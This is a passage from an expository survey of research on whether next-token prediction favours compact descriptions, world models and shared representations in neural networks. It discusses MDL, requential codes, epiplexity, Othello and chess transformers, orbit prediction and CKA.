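The same mathematics applies within a single prompt. A language model can learn a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, given ten pairs of numbers that follow a linear rule, it can often predict the second number in an eleventh pair.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) treats the network's weights as a learning procedure. As the network reads examples, its internal activity comes to encode a temporary model of them, which predicts the next example. The sum of the losses along the sequence is the prequential code length of the examples, with the network as the training program. Pretraining on many such sequences therefore shortens prequential codes.

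A network needs many more examples to identify a complex temporary model than a simple one that fits, and its loss stays high until it has identified the model. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore conclude that next-token loss penalises both the error and the complexity of the model learned in context.

They tested this by changing what the network had to predict. One version learned to predict new items from the examples before them, as language models do. A control version with the same architecture learned to predict items that had already appeared, so it did not have to generalise. The tasks included fitting straight lines, fitting sums of sine waves, and the code-breaking game Mastermind. With few examples, the first version made smaller errors on new items in every task. The two did equally well when given many examples, as the theory predicts, because more data reduces overfitting.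 Given 15 points from a noisy curve, the control version fitted a needlessly wiggly polynomial, while the first version fitted a smoother one.

This result doesn't establish the strong reading, because the simple model is in the activations and not in the weights. For a dataset D and a learner T, the full bound is

K(D) ≤ L_preq(D; T) + K(T), up to a constant,

and the training loss covers only the first term on the right. K(T), the complexity of the network that does the learning, is a separate quantity. Training across many tasks stops the network from simply memorising one of them, but it does not require the most compact learner. A network could hold one procedure for fitting lines and an unrelated one for Mastermind, each of which quickly finds simple models. Elmoznino and colleagues themselves propose minimising the learner's own complexity as a possible future improvement.

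Minimising the loss also did not guarantee good in-context learning. Some architectures did well on one task and poorly on another. A separate small network trained by ordinary gradient descent overtook the in-context learners on Mastermind once it had enough examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted Mastermind answers worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and used only the frequencies of past answers, so broad pretraining had not given it a short code for this game.

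### Shorter codes for larger models

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, removes much of the waste in the prequential code. It aims to describe a trained network without describing the exact text that trained it. A teacher network trains on real text. A student network generates many candidate batches of text from its own predictions, and the teacher's probabilities determine which one the student trains on next. The receiver has an identical student and random number generator, so it can produce the same candidates, and the sender only needs to transmit the position of the chosen one.

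When teacher and student agree, almost any candidate will do, and encoding its position in the list takes very few bits. The more they disagree, the further down the list the sender must search, and the more bits the position takes. The average cost per step is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from student to teacher, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text with the student's predictions. A divergence of 10 bits means searching through about 1,000 candidates. Encoding real batches this way would take far too long, but one can compute the length of the code without searching.

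For networks of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the requential code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The prequential code was longer than a list of the parameters at 32 bits each, so it gave no information about how simple the networks were. The requential code took less than 4 bits per parameter.

Qiu and colleagues then found that the number of bits needed to describe a network that reaches a fixed loss fell as the parameter count grew about a hundredfold. The same was true of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. An ensemble of eight networks has eight times as many parameters as a single network, but it took fewer bits to describe one that matched the single network's final loss. When Qiu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size, which is the usual way to use computing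 power efficiently, the number of bits grew, but more slowly than the number of parameters.

These findings weaken a simple version of the case against the strong reading. A larger network has more room for duplicate routines but may not use it. It may learn from fewer examples and so take fewer bits to specify. Part of this advantage comes from the measurement, because larger networks do more computation when they encode and decode. Qiu and colleagues think smaller networks might compress further if given the same amount of computation.

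The requential code also describes a student that learned from a teacher's samples, not an ordinary network trained on real text. The code never gets shorter during training, so if a network first memorised many separate cases and later replaced them with one general rule, the code would still include the bits for the memorised cases. It therefore can't be used to detect the kind of consolidation that the argument for shared structure needs. A short code is also evidence only that a short description exists, not that the network's parts are organised as that description suggests.

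### Description length and generalisation

A different line of work asks whether networks with shorter descriptions make fewer errors on new data. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, posted in October, turn the prequential heuristic into a theorem. They define the prequential regret as

R = L_preq − L̂

where L̂ is the code length of the training labels under the final network. In the example with four blocks, R is the 11,000 bits above the final loss. They prove that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters, under a condition that usually holds when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly but does not identify them uniquely.

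The theorem's notion of description assigns shorter codes to parameters that the training procedure produces more often when the labels vary. A network that is typical for the procedure therefore counts as simple, even if no short computer program could reproduce it. This avoids the arbitrary choice of programming language in Kolmogorov complexity, but it also means that a small regret does not imply a compact set of reusable routines.

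Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied their depth, batch size, regularisation and random seed. The regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on new images and on its training images. An established estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data correlated at only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in errors. On 99 classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the regret's correlations with the gap again exceeded 0.9. Three of those networks had negative regret, although a description length cannot be negative. They had barely learned their training data, so they did not meet the theorem's condition.

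All the networks were image classifiers of one architectural family. Yang and colleagues leave text and transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, to future work, and say that the condition of a near-perfect fit may be hard to meet in large-scale pretraining. Text contains much that no model can predict, so a pretrained model's loss stays well above zero. The experiment also compares only finished networks. It shows that those with a smaller regret generalise better, but not that training favours a small regret. Regret varied a good deal among networks trained on the same task.

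A preference for short descriptions could come from the geometry of the parameter space, even though it appears nowhere in the loss. Many parameter settings give nearly the same predictions, and some predictions correspond to far more settings than others. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a two-part code in which a solution that fills a fraction v of the parameter space takes −log₂ v bits to describe. One that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes 10 bits, and one that fills a millionth takes about 20. A solution with a larger volume needs fewer bits because its parameters can be rounded more coarsely without changing its predictions much.

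If gradient descent reached solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, it would favour short descriptions in this code without any explicit penalty on the weights. Urdshals and colleagues show that the volume can be estimated and has practical meaning, but not that gradient descent behaves this way. They tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They estimated how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance for error tightens, and compared this with the number of distinct values each parameter needed to avoid serious damage from rounding. Both quantities rose during training, and the relationship between them was almost linear over long stretches. The models took more bits to describe as they learned, as one would expect if they were absorbing more structure, but the result doesn't show whether they absorbed it as compactly as possible.

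### Adding the weights to the objective

A developer could add L(H) to a loss that omits it, but it is difficult to choose a code for the weights that gives every regular pattern a short description, as Kolmogorov complexity does for programs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such codes exist for transformers as their size grows without limit. The proof sets a transformer's weights so that it imitates a general-purpose computer, with the program stored in adjustable inputs. A suitable code then describes the weights in about as many bits as the program itself. As the limits on time and memory grow, the shortest total description comes within a constant of the shortest that any two-part code can achieve.

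Shaw and colleagues also built a version that gradient descent can optimise. It treats each weight as a range of values rather than an exact number, and it needs fewer bits when many weights cluster around a few common values. They tried it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Ordinary transformers tend to learn parity for strings of the lengths they were trained on but fail on longer ones, even though the rule that works for every length is very short.

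A conventionally trained network got every training example right but only 56.4% of the longer strings, where guessing would give about half. A network trained with the new objective, also from a random start, again fitted the training data, got 60.4% of the longer strings right, and took about 2.8 million bits to describe. Shaw and colleagues then wrote a solution by hand, using software that converts a program into transformer weights, and used it as the starting point instead. The resulting network got every longer string right and took about 870 bits to describe.

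The short solution therefore scored better on the objective by a factor of more than 3,000, and it did generalise, but training never found it from a random start. In a simpler test on a two-layer network, the weights should have clustered around a set of common values, but those values merged into a single broad group early on, and the saving in description length was lost. A better optimiser or a different code might avoid this, and parity is known to be hard for transformers, so the same may not happen with arithmetic or grammar. But the result shows that gradient descent can fail to reach a short description even when it is the best one by the stated objective. Ordinary pretraining has the same difficulty in finding short solutions, and its objective doesn't explicitly reward them.

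### A corpus with right and wrong answers

Varying the wrong answers in the training text is another way to look for a preference for short descriptions. Suppose a corpus contains both a right and a wrong answer to every problem. If the right answers follow one rule and the wrong ones are random, the wrong ones take far more bits to describe, so a network that favours short descriptions might favour the right answers. If the wrong answers also follow a consistent rule, the two sets take about the same number of bits, and the network might have no preference between them.

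Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on transformers trained from scratch. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one in the same format. In one condition the errors were random, and in another a single false rule generated all the errors for each type of problem.

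The obvious measure is how often the network gives the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one, but this comparison is biased. If an error can take 12 forms, a network that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data might give the correct solution a probability of 1/2 and each wrong one 1/24. It would win every comparison without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore listed every error the generator could have produced, which came to 12 per problem on average, and computed

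share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P over all possible errors].

A network that reproduces the frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table gives the average share over four training runs. The middle column counts only the error that appeared in the corpus.

| Parameters | Random errors, all possible forms | Random errors, only the one in the corpus | Consistent false rule |
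|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

The network with 86 million parameters gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability against random errors, a real but modest preference. On a second corpus, built by a different generator, the figure was 59.4%. The smaller networks showed no preference on the main corpus. Small networks also give some probability to strings absent from their training data, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred errors. When trained on a related set of problems with no false answers, the smallest network still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers, and the largest gave less than 1%. On the second corpus, which had fewer possible errors, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters.

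The networks did not filter out consistent false rules at any size. They favoured the true solution in slightly under 50% of pairs because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, this share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. A similar test on Wikipedia, in which a fixed substitution changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", also found no preference for the original text. When a consistent false rule was more common than the truth, by 60 to 40, the networks favoured the false answer in 72% of pairs.

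Up to this point the results fit the compression account. It also makes a graded prediction, which is that a false rule with a longer description should lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this with false rules for multiplication that add an offset from a table. With a table of four offsets, for instance, the remainder of the first number after division by 4 determines which offset to add to the true product. A longer table means a longer rule, but each problem still has exactly one false answer, and the size of the errors stays about the same. The results at 86 million parameters were:

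| Offsets in the table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share against the false answer in the corpus | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Share against every answer the table could give | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The second row removes the strong support that the first row seems to give the prediction. A network that hasn't fully learned a long table spreads its probability over several offsets, so the particular false answer in the corpus gets less, while the correct answer gains nothing. An earlier experiment failed in the same way. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two, the correct solution's success rate in pairs rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

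Both tests designed to isolate description length had measured how widely the networks spread their uncertainty, so Krestnikov stopped presenting compression as a demonstrated mechanism and kept it only as the motivation for the experiments. The case of a single offset remains unexplained. It is a consistent false rule with a very short description, yet the correct answer stayed above 50% against it at every size.

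A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Krestnikov kept one table of ten offsets and varied how hard it was to work out which offset applied. Networks of 474 million parameters gave correct answers 54.9% of the probability when the errors were random and 43.4% when a single visible digit determined the offset. When the offset depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The pattern for random errors and the single digit held up to 3 billion parameters. But a rule that is easier to predict also takes less space to store, so this comparison can't separate predictability from compression. The share may also have fallen below 50% because the networks were less confident in the correct answer, not because they shifted towards the false rule, since they still gave the correct answer more probability than the false answer the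 rule selected.

There is also a problem with using MDL to predict any preference here. Let p be the probability of the correct solution and 1 − p that of all the wrong ones together. Encoding one correct and one incorrect copy takes

−log₂ p − log₂(1 − p)

bits, plus the bits that pick out the particular error. This is smallest when p is 1/2, no matter how long the false rule is. The shortest description of the corpus would therefore give the two kinds of answer equal weight, and the 59.0% is a small departure from it. Whatever produces that departure, the experiment doesn't support the idea that compression by itself leads a network to discard false structure. If a false system is regular and common enough in the data, a good compressor will learn it alongside the true one.

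### The weak and strong readings

The weak reading holds by design. The evidence supports the strong reading only as a tendency of uncertain strength. Trained networks have much shorter descriptions than their parameter counts suggest, and image classifiers with shorter descriptions tend to generalise better. The digit classifiers of Marty and colleagues also switched between cues at roughly the amounts of data where the shortest total description switches. But no experiment on language models shows that training minimises L(H) along with the loss, and on parity the optimiser failed to find the short solution even when the objective included L(H).

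Pretraining therefore need not produce the shared arithmetic routine that saves 9,000 bits in the earlier example. Sharing may still arise, because a routine used for two kinds of text is trained on both and so improves sooner. Sharing would then be likely where the two kinds of text need nearly the same computation and training data are scarce, and less likely where each has enough data to train its own routine.

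## Whether good prediction requires a world model

The argument for correlated abilities holds only if networks reuse something more useful than spelling and grammar, such as a world model that helps with many different questions. A common reason to expect a world model is that predicting text very well requires keeping track of what the text describes.

### World models and their substitutes

A world model encodes the state and rules of whatever produced the text. In chess, the state is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few facts about earlier moves. The rules determine which moves are legal and how each one changes the state. A network trained only on lists of moves is never given the board position, so it must have learned any internal representation of the board from those lists.

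*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives a more formal definition. A network uses a world model if it computes a simplified state of the world from its input, and then computes its output from that state alone. For instance, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn a camera image into a position on a floor plan, and then turn that position into motor commands. The state must also not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. If the input already included the robot's position on the plan, the network would not have learned anything by passing it along.

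A lookup table can give correct answers without encoding any state. It lists every sequence of chess moves in the training data with the moves that followed, so it can't predict what follows a new sequence. A set of local rules generalises further. For example, "a piece that has just moved to a square can move away from it" works in most positions. Many such rules together might nearly always produce legal moves, but they need not imply a single position, and two of them might place the same bishop on different squares.

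It is hard to distinguish a world model from information that a network contains but does not use. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that recovers a fact from a network's internal activity, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with the coordinates of cities. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the fact, but the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the encoded fact and check whether the network's output changes accordingly.

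Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test whether a model has a world model using only its outputs. They use worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model that tracks the state should accept the same ones. If the sequences lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the model should accept it only after that one. That continuation may be many moves long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

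### The hidden-state argument

Suppose a source of text passes through states the reader can't see, and two contexts leave it in states with different probabilities for the next token. A predictor that gives the same probabilities in both contexts is wrong in at least one, so its loss is higher than necessary. The best possible predictor must therefore distinguish every such pair of contexts.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A reader who starts partway through doesn't know the source's place in the cycle. The best strategy is to keep a probability for each of the three places and update it after every token. Let η be the row of these probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry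 in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits token x and moves to state j. The new probabilities are

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

A reader who has seen 01 knows that the random digit comes next, because no other place in the cycle produces a 0 followed by a 1. If the reader has seen 10 instead, either digit could have been the random one. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after that is always 0 following 01 and is 1 three times in four following 10. A predictor that treated the two contexts alike would predict the next token just as well but the following one worse, unless it could reread the earlier tokens. Transformers can do this, so it does not follow that they must carry the whole state forward from one token to the next.

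Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources of this kind and looked for the ideal reader's probabilities in the networks' activity. For one source with three hidden states, these probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The same fractal appeared in two dimensions of the network's 64-dimensional activity and became clearer during training. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, so their method was not simply imposing the shape.

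Another source led to 36 different sets of probabilities, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's encodings closely matched the distances between these sets (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had encoded distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token. This is good evidence that prediction can lead to state tracking, but the sources had only a few hidden states, and the method, a probe, doesn't show how the network used the encoding.

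### Rare facts and near-optimal predictors

The hidden-state argument applies to the best possible predictor, which trained networks at best approximate. In chess, a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it has returned to its original square. Two boards can therefore look identical but allow different moves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overlooking the king's history affects one token in a million and adds 10 bits of surprise to that token. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001 bits per token, so a developer comparing two models by their loss could hardly tell which had learned the rule.

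In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the rule would matter 10,000 times and save 100,000 bits. The shortest total description of the corpus would therefore include the rule if describing the rule took fewer than 100,000 bits. But a network trained by gradient descent would get a useful signal about the rule from only one token in a million. It might never learn the rule, or might learn a cruder one that works in the most common cases.

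A model can even make nearly perfect predictions without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. But if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full. They also prove that a model has recovered the states and rules if it is right about every possible next token in every context, but the game shows that a model that is right almost everywhere has not necessarily recovered almost all of them.

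Even a perfect predictor doesn't have to contain a compact world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that task performance can't distinguish between internal solutions with zero training error. One such solution could be an enormous table with a row for every context. The table's size is a disadvantage only under the strong reading of compression pressure.

### Structure for a predictor with limited computing power

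The most useful world model may also depend on how much computation a predictor can do. Finzi and colleagues built this limit into their measure of structural information, which they call epiplexity. It starts from the same total as the minimum description length principle, but considers only programs that can calculate the probability of the data within a time limit T. For data X, let P* be the program with the smallest total

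|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected code length of the data. The total then splits into two parts:

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity, and

H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X), the time-bounded entropy.

The epiplexity is the learnable structure, and the time-bounded entropy is whatever remains unpredictable for a program with that much time.

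A pseudorandom number generator can stretch a 256-bit secret seed into a million bits that look like coin tosses. Their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits, because a short program containing the generator and the seed can print them. But if the generator is secure, no practical program can predict the bits better than chance without the seed, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is almost zero. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that secure generators exist. Data can therefore have a very short description and still contain almost nothing that a network could learn.

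In other cases, there is more structure worth learning when computing power is limited. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A program with enough time can predict a distant future state by applying this rule repeatedly, which takes only a few lines of code. A faster program could instead recognise recurring objects, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and predict the state from their speeds and the results of their collisions. This program is longer because it has to describe all the objects.

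Finzi and colleagues tested this idea on a system simpler than the Game of Life, a row of cells that also produces moving objects. They have not proved that the Game of Life behaves the same way. They trained some networks to predict the final state directly and others to work through the steps in between. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity grew as training continued. Beyond a certain amount of computation, step-by-step prediction suddenly became better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because the networks had learned the simple rule. The best world model for a predictor with limited computation may therefore describe gliders and collisions, even though the source contains only cells.

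Predicting data may also require more structure than generating it. An author can choose the murderer before writing a detective story, but a reader has to infer who it is from the clues. Finzi and colleagues created a similar situation by generating sequences from random tables of transition probabilities and showing the network only part of each table. The network learned to use the part it saw and to estimate the rest from the sequence. The estimated epiplexity was higher than when the network saw the whole table or none of it.

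### More structure despite a higher loss

The order of the data can also change what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final board, which the network could work out by applying the moves. The other gave the board first, so the network had to infer how the game might have reached it. Kolmogorov complexity is the same for both orders, apart from a small term. But with enough computing power, putting the board first led to a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity.

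Finzi and colleagues then trained both networks further on two new tasks. Both were about equally good at finding the best move in a chess puzzle, but the network that had seen the board first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, and by how much. The harder prediction problem had apparently led it to learn more about chess positions. So one can't rank training sets by how much reusable structure they teach just by comparing their losses. This does not mean that raising the loss on a fixed problem would help, because the losses here belong to different prediction problems.

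Finzi and colleagues compared text, chess games and small photographs under the same limit on computation. Text had the highest estimated epiplexity and the photographs had the lowest, although the photographs contained the most information in total. More than 99% of that information was unpredictable detail in the pixels. A larger-scale estimate, based on published measurements of how loss falls with model size and data, also ranked text first and images last. They suggest that this difference partly explains why pretraining on text helps with a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images.

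Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance. A million bits about chess openings count as much as a million bits about arithmetic, even if only the arithmetic helps with invoices. The estimates also depend on how the data are presented. For images, they rose considerably when the networks received tokens summarising patches of a picture instead of individual pixels.

### Board games, maps and orbits

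Early tests on Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over their opponent's discs, seemed to show that prediction produces world models. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Probes could recover the state of the board from the network's activity, and changing the encoded board changed the moves it predicted. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, and that adding a vector to its activity is enough to control its behaviour. It also found hints of several separate mechanisms for predicting legal moves late in the game.

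Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on artificially generated games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when they led to the same board. Strong players reach only a small fraction of the possible positions, so their moves may reveal less about the rules.

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of routes used the shortest path, another used the shortest path under randomly varied street lengths, and a third consisted of random walks. To test how the models handled detours, they sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The table gives the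 results.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current intersection found by probe | Score on prefixes leading to the same state | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, but a few detours were enough to make it fail. Even the model trained on random routes lacked a coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this result, because routes from the real map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate reconstruction.

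Training on random routes produced a more robust model than training on shortest routes, which suggests that variety in the data matters. But the random set also contained about 40 times as many tokens, and the model trained on it was larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

In later work, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a trained network uses the state of the world when it learns something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. Its predicted positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

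F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The forces the transformer predicted did not follow Newton's law. A program that searches for formulas found a different, physically meaningless law for each of five collections of solar systems, and one of these laws did not depend on distance. The same procedure found Newton's law when the predictor received the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer could therefore predict orbits accurately without a law of motion that it could reuse to predict forces.

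The 2025 tests on Othello suggest that networks trained to predict the next move keep the distinctions that affect that move and blur many of the others. The boards they reconstructed often had some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both.

### Tests from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to the format of the data. The 2025 transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training nothing in the input showed that neighbouring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up.

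What their transformers learned then depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described the orbits, and the second Newtonian, after the physicist who explained them.

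Generic transformers can therefore learn to encode the gravitational force under the right conditions. The Keplerian model still predicted the orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Both are world models in a sense, but in this experiment the pressure to predict well favoured a description of ellipses over a law that would also apply to other kinds of motion.

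In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on chess games and searched for positions where the models break the rules. The models trained on the largest sets of games chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But they did worse against an opponent that always played legally and chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against one model trained on 16 million human games, this opponent forced an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves.

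A probe could often recover the correct board even when the model made an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe. In about four out of five cases where the model then made an illegal move, the recovered board showed that the move was illegal. Training the network to output the board along with its next move barely changed how often it made illegal moves. But the probe used only the network's last layer, and earlier layers might have used the board in a form that this test missed. The test also counts a single illegal move as a failure, so it can show that the rules the models learned have gaps, but it doesn't show that the models have no representation of the board.

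Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found that a small change to the prediction task can determine whether a network learns a general rule. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obeyed simple rules. In one world, "left" always undid "right", so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right must lead from 1 to 2. The networks trained on 95% of the transitions, and the other 5% could be inferred from those and the rule. When the networks saw every state along a path, they learned the training transitions, which they could do by memorizing each one separately, but did no better than chance on the others.

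Detkov and Thomson then used the same paths but hid the states in between, so the networks had to work out where two actions led without seeing where the first one ended. Accuracy on the missing transitions rose to 96% on average, across three kinds of rule and several architectures. The networks still failed to learn that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns to the start. A transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the transitions right when they needed one step of inference, but only 49% when they needed two. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy on the two-step inferences to 95%.

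Pretrained language models with up to 4 billion parameters showed a similar effect when trained on the family relations of 512 renamed people. When the sentences named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), the models inferred about 1% of the missing facts correctly. When the sentences left that person out, the models inferred 73% of missing grandparents. The second kind of sentence comes close to stating who the grandparent is, which makes the inference easier. In the artificial version of this task, removing such hints lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, still far above chance.

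### What a low loss implies

A model whose loss is close to the lowest possible must distinguish hidden states wherever they make a large and frequent difference to the next token. If its loss exceeds the lowest possible by an average of ε bits per token, contexts where the expected excess is at least c bits can make up at most a fraction ε/c of the text, because the expected excess is never negative. For example, with an average excess of 0.01 bits per token, the expected excess can be one bit or more in at most 1% of contexts. This limit is hard to apply to human writing because nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

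The limit also applies only to text like the training text, so it does not rule out failures after detours, on unusual chess positions, or on facts that a model could infer but has never seen. It also does not require two tasks to use the same encoding of the state.

Networks learned more reusable structure when they had to infer something missing from the data, such as the moves that led to a chess position or the state between two actions. Ordinary writing leaves much for readers to infer, but it also states and repeats many facts that a model can memorise. How much of a language model's knowledge takes a reusable form probably depends on the balance between implicit and explicit information, which the loss alone does not measure.

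## Whether many tasks lead to one representation

Predicting ordinary text involves many tasks, such as adding up an invoice, following a chess game, and working out who somebody's grandmother is. A network that learns just one of these tasks can rely on a shortcut that is useless for the rest. If it has to learn all of them, there may be so few ways to succeed that the tasks end up depending on the same structure. The variety of tasks would then push networks towards shared representations, whether or not training favours short descriptions.

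### Three meanings of sharing

Researchers use the word "shared" for three different relations, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

In a standard transformer, nearly every weight takes part in processing every token, so almost any two tasks use the same weights. This reveals little about what the tasks have in common, because one set of weights can contain two unrelated routines, much as one computer can run two unrelated programs.

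A network's activity for an input is a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Two models have similar geometry if inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. This similarity is a relation between models, so it does not show how the tasks within either model depend on each other.

Two abilities can depend on the same component of a network, so that improving the component improves both. The argument for correlated abilities depends on this kind of shared structure. Researchers can establish it only by intervening in the network, because a probe can read features that the network does not use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes forming a representation from using it. To show that the network uses one representation for both abilities, researchers have to edit that representation and observe the expected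 change in each ability.

Most research on whether many tasks lead to one representation measures geometry, so its bearing on common components is indirect.

### Centred kernel alignment

A standard measure of similar geometry is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Give two models the same n inputs, and write the activity of each as a table with one row per input. Call the tables X and Y. They can have different numbers of columns, because one model may be wider than the other. Subtract each column's average, and compute

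K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.

The entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of rows i and j. It is positive when inputs i and j lie in similar directions from the average point, and negative when they lie in opposite directions. K and L both have n rows and n columns, so one can compare them entry by entry:

CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / √[(sum of Kᵢⱼ²) × (sum of Lᵢⱼ²)].

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's points or enlarging them by the same factor does not affect it.

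Suppose one model places three cities on a line at −1, 0 and 1, and another places them at −1, −1 and 2. The sum of the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ is 9, and the denominator is 2 × 6, or 12, so CKA is 0.75. The score is fairly high even though the second model places the first two cities at the same point.

CKA also doesn't measure whether a model has one representation or several. A model might have one set of features for invoices and a separate set for physics problems, in different columns of X. Its K is the sum of the K for each set. Another model with the same two sets has the same K, so their CKA is 1, the maximum, although neither model shares anything between the two tasks. Conversely, two models might each use a single component for all arithmetic but encode numbers so differently that their CKA is low.

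### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data with different objectives. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Images and text are like different shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either might recover the same underlying structure.

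Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. They listed the ten images nearest to each image in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The alignment score is the average fraction of items that appear in both lists. Language models with a lower prediction loss aligned better with vision models, and the better-aligned models also scored higher on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But the alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

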